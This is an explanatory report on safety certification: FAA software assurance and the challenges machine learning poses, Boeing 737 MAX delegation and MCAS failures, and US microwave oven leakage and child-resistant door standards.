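Engineers can count how often hydraulic pumps wear out, but software doesn't wear out. A programming error is in every copy from the first day and causes trouble whenever the right conditions arise. If both channels in the example run the same program, they share its errors, so their failures aren't independent and multiplying their probabilities isn't valid.

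Engineers may be able to test every state of a simple system, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex systems. It lets manufacturers rely instead on development assurance, a disciplined and documented process for preventing and finding mistakes. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous the process has to be.

The accepted process for software is DO-178C, a consensus standard that the private body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, from A for software whose malfunction could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Developers write down what the software must do and break this into more detailed requirements. They then trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves and test whether the code meets it.

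The standard also sets how much of the program the tests must exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and people other than the developers must carry out many of the checks. This process should reveal code that serves no requirement, because it can't be traced to one.

A level A rating is therefore based on how people built and checked the software, not on a measured failure rate of less than one per billion hours. The process is good at catching code that departs from its requirements, but offers less protection when the requirements are wrong.

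### What changes with machine learning

Machine learning produces software that cannot be traced from requirement to code. A developer trains a neural network by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights until the network performs well on example data. Nobody writes a requirement for an individual weight or can explain which requirement it serves. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, concludes that this makes existing software guidance inadequate for such systems.

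The usual tests of coverage are of little help with neural networks. The code that runs a network is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, so a few tests may exercise every line. They would reveal little about how the network behaves on an unusual image of a runway, because its behaviour depends on the weights. Engineers also struggle to list the ways the network could fail, which section 25.1309 requires them to do before they can calculate anything.

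The FAA distinguishes systems whose training is finished before they enter service from systems that keep learning in flight. Engineers can at least examine a fixed version of a finished system, and any retrained version has to go through safety assurance again. A system that keeps learning would need checks built into its learning, or repeated certification, and the FAA has made such systems a lower priority. It thought internationally agreed methods for the most critical finished systems might be possible in three to five years.

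In the meantime, the FAA wants companies to start with functions whose failure would have minor effects, and to gain experience on drones and experimental aircraft. It agrees on criteria with applicants project by project, and insists that the designer remains responsible for the system. In its view, AI can do an autopilot's job but can't be a copilot, because a copilot is someone who can be held accountable.

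The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing more general rules first. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two stages. By September 2026 EASA was working on how to apply the framework to each area of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

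In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that, in place of traceable code, it would want developers to show how they chose and labelled the training data, whether the data represent the system's operating conditions, and how well the system copes with conditions they don't cover. Developers would then monitor the system in service for declining performance. The amount of evidence would depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the output. A tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody independently checks everything it produces.

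EASA's earlier guidance covered AI that assists people or acts under their oversight. In June 2026 EASA released a draft that also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

Both regulators are also waiting for a consensus standard. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019, and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed where existing standards fall short for machine learning. The new standard is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning, are due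 in mid-2027.

Run-time assurance is one way to use a learned component before anyone can fully certify it. A simpler, conventional monitor watches the component and hands control to a proven backup if the aircraft approaches a safety limit. Engineers can certify the monitor and the backup by established methods. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the report of a three-year research project, examined this approach but still called for new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Run-time assurance looks promising for tasks such as keeping an aircraft above a minimum height, where the limit is easy to state and the backup can simply climb. It is less useful when the component's job is to recognise objects, because a conventional monitor may be unable to detect that the component has misread the scene.

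### What happens after an accident

Certification relies on people anticipating failures, and they miss some, so the regime puts a lot of effort into learning from aircraft in service. Manufacturers must report certain failures and defects to the FAA. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976, which picks up problems before anyone is hurt.

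The 1926 Act had the Commerce Department both write aviation rules and investigate accidents, so it could end up investigating the results of its own decisions. Since 1967 the National Transportation Safety Board has investigated civil aviation accidents. It can recommend changes but can't order them, and the FAA, which writes the rules, decides whether to act.

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. This is an order to inspect, repair or modify the affected aircraft, or to limit how they fly. Owners may not operate an aircraft that doesn't comply. UL had no equivalent power over the Federal Pacific circuit breakers already in people's homes.

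Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer also can't rely on a calculation that a failure will happen less than once in a billion hours if relevant experience in service indicates that the failure can occur.

Changing the rules for future designs takes far longer than issuing a directive. In 2010 an advisory group recommended changes to section 25.1309. The FAA published its proposal, *System Safety Assessments* (2022), 12 years later, and the final rule of the same name in August 2024. The rule was meant partly to reduce risks seen in accidents and incidents in service, and it includes the limits on hidden failures that apply to the two-channel example.

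The FAA handles some of the delay by granting approvals case by case. In June 2026 it proposed adding the ones it uses most often to Part 25, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*. The machine learning criteria it now agrees on with individual companies could eventually become general rules in the same way.

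## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA lets private people, including manufacturers' own staff, make findings on its behalf, a practice called delegation. Delegation is older than the agency, but it received its closest scrutiny after two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

### From pilots' doctors to whole companies

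The first delegates in the FAA's chronology of the programme were 50 doctors, whom the government appointed as aviation medical examiners in 1927. In legislation passed in 1938, Congress considered how to bring the private sector into certification. The government appointed the first Designated Engineering Representatives in 1940, along with factory inspectors and pilot examiners. These were all individual appointments, but from 1956 the government also delegated to organisations, beginning with aircraft manufacturers. It later added separate schemes for firms that modified or repaired aircraft. In 2009 the FAA replaced these schemes with a single one, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

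Each time the programme grew, officials said that private designees would save the government money and serve applicants faster than the FAA could. On one occasion they also argued that safety would improve, because FAA staff freed from routine tasks could work on more important ones.

Congressman Jack Brooks criticised delegation at a hearing in 1973, saying that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves", and called for exceptionally critical oversight. The FAA's Administrator replied that the law recognised a practical need for the private sector's technical skills in certification. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board said the problems his agency had seen generally came from how the FAA ran the programme, not from the idea of delegation, a view that the 737 MAX has tested more severely than any other case so far.

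### Who employs, pays and supervises the representatives

The fullest account of delegation at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, and they were openly angry at Boeing and the FAA. The report's facts are more reliable than its judgments, because the staff had about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews, and many of the findings rest on Boeing's own emails and presentations.

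Before the ODA system, the FAA appointed each engineering representative. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but all dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the ODA system, the FAA authorises the company, and an experienced company such as Boeing appoints its own representatives with little FAA involvement. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives, and it paid them and supervised their work. Its managers also acted as intermediaries between them and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of enquiries the specialists had to answer.

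An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that the older representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought the newer system lacked that check. The FAA can still remove a representative, but it rarely does, and one removal under the older system took more than three years.

The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and handle anything new or safety-critical itself. On the 737 MAX, it initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. According to an international review commissioned by the FAA, the office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work.

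The FAA knew about the conflict of interest before it certified the MAX. In December 2015 it settled 13 enforcement investigations into Boeing, most of them over known problems that the company had failed to correct or had reported late. The settlement required the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit to stop advocating for the company. Boeing paid $12 million and would owe another $24 million if it broke the agreement. Its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, so fines of this size could hardly have changed its behaviour.

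### What MCAS did

The MAX was the fourth generation of the 737, which was first certified in 1967. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them differently, which made it less stable in certain conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight control computer.

MCAS relied on a sensor on the outside of the fuselage that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When the sensor's reading was high in certain flight conditions, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down. The pilots could counter the movement, but MCAS could then activate again. To stop it completely, they had to use two switches that cut electrical power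 to the stabiliser controls.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally.

On 28 October 2018 this happened on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, after a mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the two switches, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and all 157 people on board died.

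Lion Air's maintenance was also at fault. Its mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair turned out to show another aircraft, and the FAA later closed the American firm that had rebuilt the sensor. Better maintenance might have prevented the first crash, but sensors do fail in service, and certification is supposed to ensure that an airliner survives those failures.

### How a single sensor passed certification

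Despite the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures, the safety of MCAS depended heavily on the assumption that the crew would respond correctly. A bad sensor could bring down the aircraft unless the pilots quickly stopped the unwanted activation it caused.

Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's hazard assessment recorded that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic, and the finding appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing still kept its assumption about how pilots would respond. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. The FAA's acting head acknowledged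 this in May 2019.

MCAS also became more powerful late in development. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds, so that the aircraft would meet the FAA's requirements on behaviour near a stall. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. One of the two managers, the chief project engineer, later told the committee's staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react.

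Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The certification now relied on pilots to respond within seconds to a system that most of them had never heard of.

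Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 MAX aircraft on firm order, so the clause could have cost Boeing at least $200 million. In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. According to the minutes, they were concerned that presenting it as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact", and an authorised representative concurred. Boeing's lawyer told the committee in 2020 that the team had only decided to keep using the name MCAS. In the minutes, however, that decision applies only to communication inside the company.

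### Concerns that never reached the FAA

Boeing's representatives noticed several of the problems that later caused the crashes. In December 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues, especially the test pilots, discounted these concerns. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "no real requirement violation". The House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about the concerns. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test and didn't report it to the FAA either.

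Most of this broke no rule, because representatives had no specific duty to pass on such concerns. Their role was to decide whether the aircraft met the requirements, and some seem to have treated that as their whole job.

The "AOA Disagree" alert is a different case, because the aircraft did not match their approved design. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which more than 80 per cent of the fleet lacked. Boeing identified the problem in August 2017, and a representative agreed to postpone the fix until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert didn't work. The FAA said its safety rules hadn't required the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every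 aircraft.

Pressure from managers may explain some of the silence. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two senior managers on the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but didn't think pressure was a significant problem.

These cases partly support what the safety board's chairman said in 1973. Delegation had put knowledgeable people in the right place, and one of them asked the crucial question almost three years before the first crash. The FAA could have kept delegation while giving them a duty to report and direct contact with its own engineers. But they depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion, and that dependence is inherent in delegating to a manufacturer's employees.

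### When FAA managers overruled their own specialists

The committee also described cases in which the FAA's specialists did object but their managers sided with Boeing. One involved the rudder cables on the 737 MAX and another the lightning protection on the larger 787 Dreamliner. In both, specialists thought Boeing's design was potentially unsafe and didn't comply with the rules.

Managers are entitled to disagree with their specialists, and a few cases can't show how often Boeing got its way. A survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in late 2019 and early 2020 suggests a wider problem. Of the respondents from the aircraft certification service, 56 per cent thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to a knife fight in which the FAA brought "Nerf weapons". However, only a quarter of the staff replied, and unhappy employees may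 have been more likely to do so. Most respondents also thought their immediate manager supported safety.

Taking work back from Boeing would not have been enough by itself, because the FAA's own reviewers could also miss problems. After a battery caught fire on a parked 787 in 2013, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA's reviewers had not noticed the omission.

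### The case for delegation

The FAA argued that the system as a whole worked. The agency and Boeing both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. In May 2019 Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, reminded foreign regulators that American airlines had flown 90 million flights in ten years with one passenger death.

Engineers employed by manufacturers had helped to certify many of the aircraft behind that remarkable record, so it is good evidence that delegation can coexist with very safe flying. It is weaker evidence for the version of delegation that began in 2009, because many of those aircraft were designed earlier. It also covers only American airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes. The House committee responded to the argument that the MAX had complied with the rules by saying that if an aircraft model could comply and still crash twice in five months,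 the system needed repair.

After the crashes, the Transportation Secretary appointed a special committee to review certification. It reported in January 2020 and supported keeping delegation. It also stressed that the applicant must always show compliance and the FAA must determine that the applicant has complied, whoever does the checking.

The best argument for delegation is that the FAA could never hire enough experts to do the work itself. Congress clarified the law on designees in 1950 partly because the government needed private expertise to keep up with a growing industry, and aircraft have become far more complicated since. Regulators in other countries delegate too. By 2018 four American manufacturers were approving about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. To take over all of Boeing's delegated work, the FAA might have had to recruit more than a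 thousand engineers, many of them probably from Boeing. After a few years away from design work, these engineers would know less about the newest aircraft than the people they were checking.

This is a convincing argument against abolishing delegation, but it doesn't show that 24 engineers were enough to oversee Boeing. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its staff warned that a planned reorganisation would cut its engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent. They thought that audits months or years later would probably miss unsafe designs. The unions had an interest in protecting FAA jobs, but they were right about the danger. The FAA office overseeing Boeing didn't learn about the more powerful MCAS until after a crash had killed 189 people.

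### The 2020 reform act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It left the representatives on the manufacturer's payroll but tried to make them more independent and the FAA better informed. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, operates a safety-critical flight function without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve each new representative. The Act also protects representatives' right to talk to the agency directly and provides for penalties if a company's managers interfere with their work.

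The FAA now does more of the certification work itself, as its approval of the MAX 7, a shorter version of the aircraft, shows. The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 in August after almost a decade of review, and said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, crew alerts and human factors (how people interact with the aircraft). It required Boeing to change the flight-control software and the alerting system and redesign the engine anti-ice system to meet the Act's requirements and the safety board's recommendations. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the FAA approved the largest version, the MAX 10, on 20 October.

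These approvals suggest that the FAA has taken back much of the critical work on these aircraft. They are weaker evidence of what it would do on a future programme, because everyone involved knew the public would be watching the next 737 MAX closely.

### The door plug and Boeing's present authority

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The bolts that should have held it in place were missing. Unlike the MCAS design fault, this was a production fault.

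FAA inspectors had also missed the failure. The agency had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and was still issuing them itself in January 2024. These certificates are issued at the very end of production, when finished panels cover much of the work, so it may be too late for anyone issuing them to find a missing bolt.

After the blowout the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA has since raised the limit in stages, to 47 by the summer of 2026. A production limit puts more pressure on Boeing than the 2015 fine did, because every aircraft it can't build delays revenue.

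The FAA has also returned to Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787, which it had withdrawn for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued the certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) then let Boeing issue all of them from 20 July 2026. It said that Boeing and its own inspectors had made comparable findings about production quality over eight months, and that the inspectors could now spend more time on the earlier stages of assembly. Officials had made much the same argument when they expanded delegation decades before, but the door plug failure makes it more persuasive here.

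Alternating weeks was a sensible test, because if Boeing's staff had been more lenient, they should have found fewer faults in their weeks than the FAA found in its own. But the FAA's announcement gives no figures. Boeing's staff also knew that their employer's authority depended on the comparison, so they may be less careful once it is over. The trial covered only the final check on finished aircraft, so it can't show whether Boeing's representatives would now report a dangerous design.

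Boeing never lost its wider authorisation, the ODA, which the FAA renewed in May 2025 for three years from 1 June. The agency describes the ODA unit as an independent group within the company. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports an interview in which Bryan Bedford, the FAA's Administrator, said he wanted to be "more collaborative" with Boeing without softening the requirements.

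The FAA still decides whether to certify a new design and how much production may increase, and its inspectors remain in Boeing's factories. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Boeing had completed one regulatory step for a new 737 assembly line but still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from the line.

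## Microwave ovens and the federal leakage limit

The US government regulates microwave ovens much more lightly than aircraft. No official approves a new model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer declares that the oven meets a federal limit on leaking radiation, and the FDA tests a sample of ovens and can order repairs if the declaration is wrong. This system is easier to defend for ovens because testers can directly measure how much radiation a finished oven leaks, whereas nobody can measure an aircraft failure rate of one in a billion flight hours.

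The main hazard is heat. A tube called a magnetron produces microwaves, the oven's metal walls reflect them, and the water in the food absorbs them and heats up. Microwaves heat body tissue in the same way, according to the FDA's *Microwave Ovens*, a guide for consumers. The eyes and testes are especially vulnerable because they have relatively little blood flow to carry the heat away. Microwaves can also heat tissue inside the body without triggering the temperature sensors in the skin, so a person may not feel a leak. But they are non-ionising, so they can't knock electrons out of atoms and damage cells the way X-rays do.

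Engineers measure exposure in milliwatts per square centimetre (mW/cm²), the power arriving at each square centimetre of a surface. Exposures of around 300 mW/cm² have given rabbits cataracts. Federal health officials reported that a man developed a cataract after a year of repeated exposure to an estimated 100 mW/cm². In the 1960s nobody knew whether much lower levels could cause harm over many years.

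### The television recall and the 1968 act

Congress acted because of radiation from televisions. In May 1967 General Electric recalled 90,000 colour sets that were thought to emit dangerous levels of X-rays. The company had told federal health officials about the possible problem in January, according to *The Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act of 1968* (Tran, 2006). The officials couldn't order tests or a recall, because the sets had exceeded only a voluntary industry limit. They first said they had no evidence that any viewer had received too much radiation, then admitted that people sitting close to a set might have.

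In October 1967, as the House hearings on a radiation bill were ending, workers at a Gulf Oil laboratory in Pennsylvania entered a room where a particle accelerator was still running and received high doses of radiation. Safety interlocks stop a machine from running while a door or guard is open. The accelerator had them, but neither the company nor the state required routine checks of them.

In 1967 the Defense Department surveyed 30 microwave ovens at Walter Reed Hospital and found that 24 leaked potentially hazardous radiation, including one that leaked enough to cause cataracts.

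The Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act became law in October 1968. It let the government set binding radiation limits for electronic products and make manufacturers repair, replace or refund products that exceeded them. The electronics industry lobbied hard against the stronger Senate version. The final act lowered the maximum fine from $400,000 to $300,000, restricted factory inspections and dropped a requirement to review each standard every two years.

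A much larger survey in 1970 covered 4,700 ovens and found that 10 per cent leaked more than the industry's voluntary maximum. Manufacturers then corrected about 10,000 ovens that seemed likely to exceed it. The survey is probably a better guide to ovens in general than the Walter Reed figure, which came from one hospital, but the two surveys used different standards, so they can't show whether ovens had improved. *Microwave Oven Survey Results in Arkansas During 1970* (Oates, Snellings and Wilson, 1973) found that maintenance was the important factor in keeping leakage low, so a limit for new ovens would not be enough by itself.

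### What the federal standard requires

The government issued its microwave oven standard, which applies to ovens made after 6 October 1971, in October 1970. The current text is section 1030.10 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products*. At any point 5 cm or more from its surface, an oven may leak no more than 1 mW/cm² before a customer buys it and no more than 5 mW/cm² afterwards. The higher limit allows for some wear.

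Manufacturers can choose how to design the door and its seal to meet these limits, but the standard is more specific about interlocks. Each oven must have at least two, and no single mechanical or electrical failure may disable all of them. The primary interlock must keep leakage within the normal limit, and the secondary one must keep it at or below 5 mW/cm².

At least one interlock must be concealed, so that nobody can easily run the oven with its door open. It must be impossible to operate with any part of the body or any object with a straight insertable length of 10 cm. If the interlock is magnetic, a strong test magnet placed on the outside of the oven must not operate it.

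The oven also needs a monitor that checks one or both interlocks. If a monitored interlock fails, the monitor must disable the oven until somebody repairs it. Some ovens in the 1970s did this by blowing a fuse. Like a backup channel in an aircraft, an unmonitored interlock could fail unnoticed and leave the other interlock as the only protection.

### Testing with a glass of water

To test an oven, a technician puts a glass or plastic beaker at the centre of the cavity, holding 275 ml of tap water, give or take 15 ml, at about 20°C. The technician runs the oven at full power and looks for the place where it leaks most. Many ovens have a stirrer that keeps changing the pattern of microwaves inside, so the measurement must last at least one full stirrer cycle. The technician tests with the door closed and again with the door in any other position that still lets the oven run. The result must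 be below the limit even after allowing for measurement error.

The water stands in for food and absorbs much of the energy, so an empty oven usually leaks more. *Radiation Leakage of Before-Sale and Used Microwave Ovens* (Thansandote, Gajda and Lecuyer, 2000) reports a Canadian survey of 60 new ovens, in which leakage averaged 0.08 mW/cm² with the water and 0.3 mW/cm² without it. Canada's regulations cover both conditions and allow up to 5 mW/cm² from an empty oven. The American test uses only the water load, so it doesn't measure leakage from an oven started empty by mistake.

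People rarely stand with their faces 5 cm from an oven, and exposure falls quickly with distance. If all the leakage comes from a single point on the surface and spreads out evenly, then at 50 cm, ten times as far away, it covers 100 times the area. An oven leaking 5 mW/cm² at 5 cm would then expose a person at 50 cm to 0.05 mW/cm². A new oven at the 1 mW/cm² limit would expose them to 0.01 mW/cm².

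This is an approximation. Real leaks can come from a long gap beside the door or from the whole window screen, and exposure falls more slowly with distance when close to such a long or wide source. Kitchen surfaces can also reflect microwaves. The FDA nevertheless gives the same rough figure, with exposure at 20 inches about one-hundredth of that at 2 inches.

### How manufacturers, the FDA and UL divide the work

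Under the law, manufacturers "certify" their ovens, but this is a self-declaration, because no third party signs it. The government checks whether the manufacturer had good grounds for it. *Product Testing of Microwave Ovens for Safety Assurance* (Edler and Klein, 1971) describes how the Bureau of Radiological Health, which became part of the FDA that year, reviewed manufacturers' test programmes, examined prototypes, tested ovens in its own laboratory and measured ovens in ordinary use. In 1977 the FDA published a manual, *Procedures for Field Testing Microwave Ovens*, for FDA, state and local inspectors.

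The FDA has used its power to order repairs. It found that 36,000 General Electric ovens leaked more than the standard allowed, and the company asked to be exempted from notifying customers and fixing the ovens. The hearing officer refused because General Electric hadn't proved that the excess radiation couldn't injure anyone, and the company eventually submitted a repair plan. The burden of proof mattered because the FDA would have struggled to prove that the leaks had hurt anyone. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had lacked the data to settle a similar question about Federal Pacific's circuit breakers.

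Checks after sale are effective only if the FDA carries them out. *More Protection From Microwave Radiation Hazards Needed* (1978), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, criticized the FDA for not always reviewing manufacturers' reports promptly. By 2006, according to Tran, budget cuts had led the FDA to plan laboratory and field tests only where it had a specific reason to suspect a problem. The FDA now exempts oven manufacturers from filing product reports after the first one.

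The federal standard limits leakage from used ovens but doesn't include a test that simulates years of use. In 1971 UL was developing its own oven standard, which added mechanical tests to the federal rules. Its engineers tested whether doors, hinges, latches, seals and interlocks were strong enough and resisted wear, bending, and cooking grease and oil. A door that sags slightly after thousands of openings may leave a gap, so these tests help show whether an old oven will still meet the federal limit. UL's standard for microwave ovens is UL 923, and a UL listing gives manufacturers the third-party check that federal law doesn't require.

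### Consumers Union refuses to recommend an oven

In April 1973 Consumers Union, the non-profit publisher of *Consumer Reports*, said it couldn't recommend any of the 15 leading models it had tested. All of them leaked some radiation, and Consumers Union said nobody had shown what level was safe. It also noted that the American limit was 500 times the Soviet one.

The FDA replied that Consumers Union had compared two different kinds of limit. The American limit applied 5 cm from the oven, while the Soviet limit applied to a person's whole body over a working day. According to the FDA, someone could spend more than eight hours a day four feet from an oven leaking the American maximum without exceeding the Soviet limit. It added that a ban on all leakage would also rule out electric shavers, food mixers and vacuum cleaners.

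The FDA was right about the Soviet comparison. The point-source calculation gives an exposure of slightly under 0.01 mW/cm² at four feet (about 1.2 metres), roughly the Soviet limit. But Consumers Union had a good point about the missing research. The Bureau of Radiological Health itself told a Senate committee in 1973 that nobody in the United States had investigated the long-term effects of chronic, low-level exposure.

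Consumers Union returned to the subject in June 1976 with *Is Microwave Leakage Hazardous*, which cited a Soviet report of stunted growth and birth defects in mice exposed to 6.5 mW/cm² for two to four hours a day throughout gestation. It also cited a Polish experiment in which rabbits exposed to 3 mW/cm² for six hours a day became sicker after an infection than unexposed rabbits did.

These results justified more research, but they were weak evidence against ovens that met the standard. Regulators calculated that a person 14 inches from an oven leaking 5 mW/cm² would receive about 0.1 mW/cm². The rabbits received 30 times as much and the mice 65 times as much, for hours every day. In one US Army experiment on rats and mice, small animals were also more vulnerable than larger ones at the frequency most ovens use.

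The ovens had improved by 1976. In the official test, none of the 16 models leaked more than 0.5 mW/cm². Consumers Union then ran them empty at full power, with paper towels caught in the door to hold it as far open as the interlocks allowed. One model, a Magic Chef, leaked more than 20 mW/cm², the most the meter could measure. None of the others leaked much more than 5 mW/cm². The misuse was deliberate, but the same thing could happen by accident in a kitchen, especially since readers of *Consumer Reports* said young children often used their ovens.

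Consumers Union never got the near-zero leakage limit it seemed to want, but it did change the standard. After it petitioned the government, ovens made from October 1975 had to carry a label warning people not to use them if the door was damaged or had an object caught in it. An oven was exempt if its manufacturer could show that it would stay within the limit even then. Consumers Union's tests had also shown that people could easily defeat some interlocks that met the original rules, which helped bring in stricter rules from November 1976. In 1978, GAO said the FDA should re-evaluate the leakage limit too, because some studies had found undesirable effects at 10 mW/cm². That level was a voluntary guideline for workers, and the FDA had considered it when setting the limit. The limit is still 1 mW/cm² before sale and 5 mW/cm² afterwards.

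### What later surveys found

Later surveys found very little leakage. None of the 60 new ovens tested by Thansandote and colleagues in 1997 exceeded Canada's limits, and the highest reading with the water load was 0.4 mW/cm². They then tested 103 used ovens, which had an average age of eight and a half years and an average reading of 0.17 mW/cm². One 23-year-old oven leaked 4.5 mW/cm², above the Canadian limit of 1 but within the American limit for used ovens. A 22-year-old oven was well within both limits, so age alone doesn't explain the high reading.

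The Canadian researchers also summarise surveys from other countries. In Britain, a small number of the ovens inspected between 1980 and 1987 leaked more than 5 mW/cm². In Germany, none leaked more than 1 mW/cm².

Serious leaks usually follow obvious damage. Dewey Sprague, a radiation safety specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, had heard of only two ovens in ten years that exceeded 5 mW/cm². An exploding metal food container had punctured the window screen of one, and the other had fallen off a refrigerator. The FDA has also received reports of ovens that appear to keep running with the door open. It tells owners to stop using such ovens immediately.

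The federal standard probably contributed to the low readings. Manufacturers had started to correct leaky ovens before it took effect, and they might have kept improving their doors to avoid bad publicity. But a binding limit kept cheaper competitors from saving money on the seal. The number of injuries the standard prevented is much harder to estimate. Regulators had no documented case of injury from an oven that met it, but Consumers Union reported in 1976 that there was no evidence that radiation from any microwave oven had ever injured anyone.

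### Scalds from ovens that worked as designed

Hot food and drink injure far more people than leaking microwaves do. In one Chicago burn unit, about 10 per cent of child scalds happened when children opened a microwave oven themselves and spilled the contents. *Fusing Research and Advocacy to Prevent Scald Burns in Young Children* (Quinlan, 2019), an account by one of the unit's doctors, reports that children as young as 17 months could open the door.

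An oven can meet every leakage rule and still cause these burns. The doctors therefore proposed to UL in 2013 that UL 923 require child-resistant doors. Manufacturers held nearly half the votes on the UL panel and were generally opposed. None of them had received a complaint about such a burn, because the ovens had worked as intended. Several said that parents should watch their children more carefully. The proposal failed in 2014.

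The doctors came back with an estimate that more than 7,000 children under five nationwide had needed emergency treatment for these burns between 2002 and 2012. UL Standards & Engagement's *How Medical Researchers Used Our Standards Development Process* gives this as the total for all microwave-related burns, which seems too low, and says two-thirds of the children had removed the food themselves. Varnum's *Microwave oven safety for young children* (2017), a law firm's summary of the study, puts the total at 10,902 and the share who removed the food themselves at nearly 68 per cent, or about 7,400 children.

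The doctors also showed manufacturers a video about a boy who had been burned at age three, and recruited engineering students to design doors that would keep toddlers out. In 2017 UL set up a task group on the problem. Quinlan and a colleague joined it and became voting members of the 17-member panel. The manufacturers' trade association then submitted a new version of the proposal, which needed two-thirds of the votes cast. It passed by a single vote on 17 September 2018.

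A user must now take two distinct actions to open the door, such as sliding a catch and then pulling. UL also tests the handle of a countertop oven with a 10-pound pull, which must not open the door or move the oven. The *Standards Update Notice* (2022) from Intertek, which certifies ovens to UL 923, shows that the effective date moved from March 2023 to March 2024.

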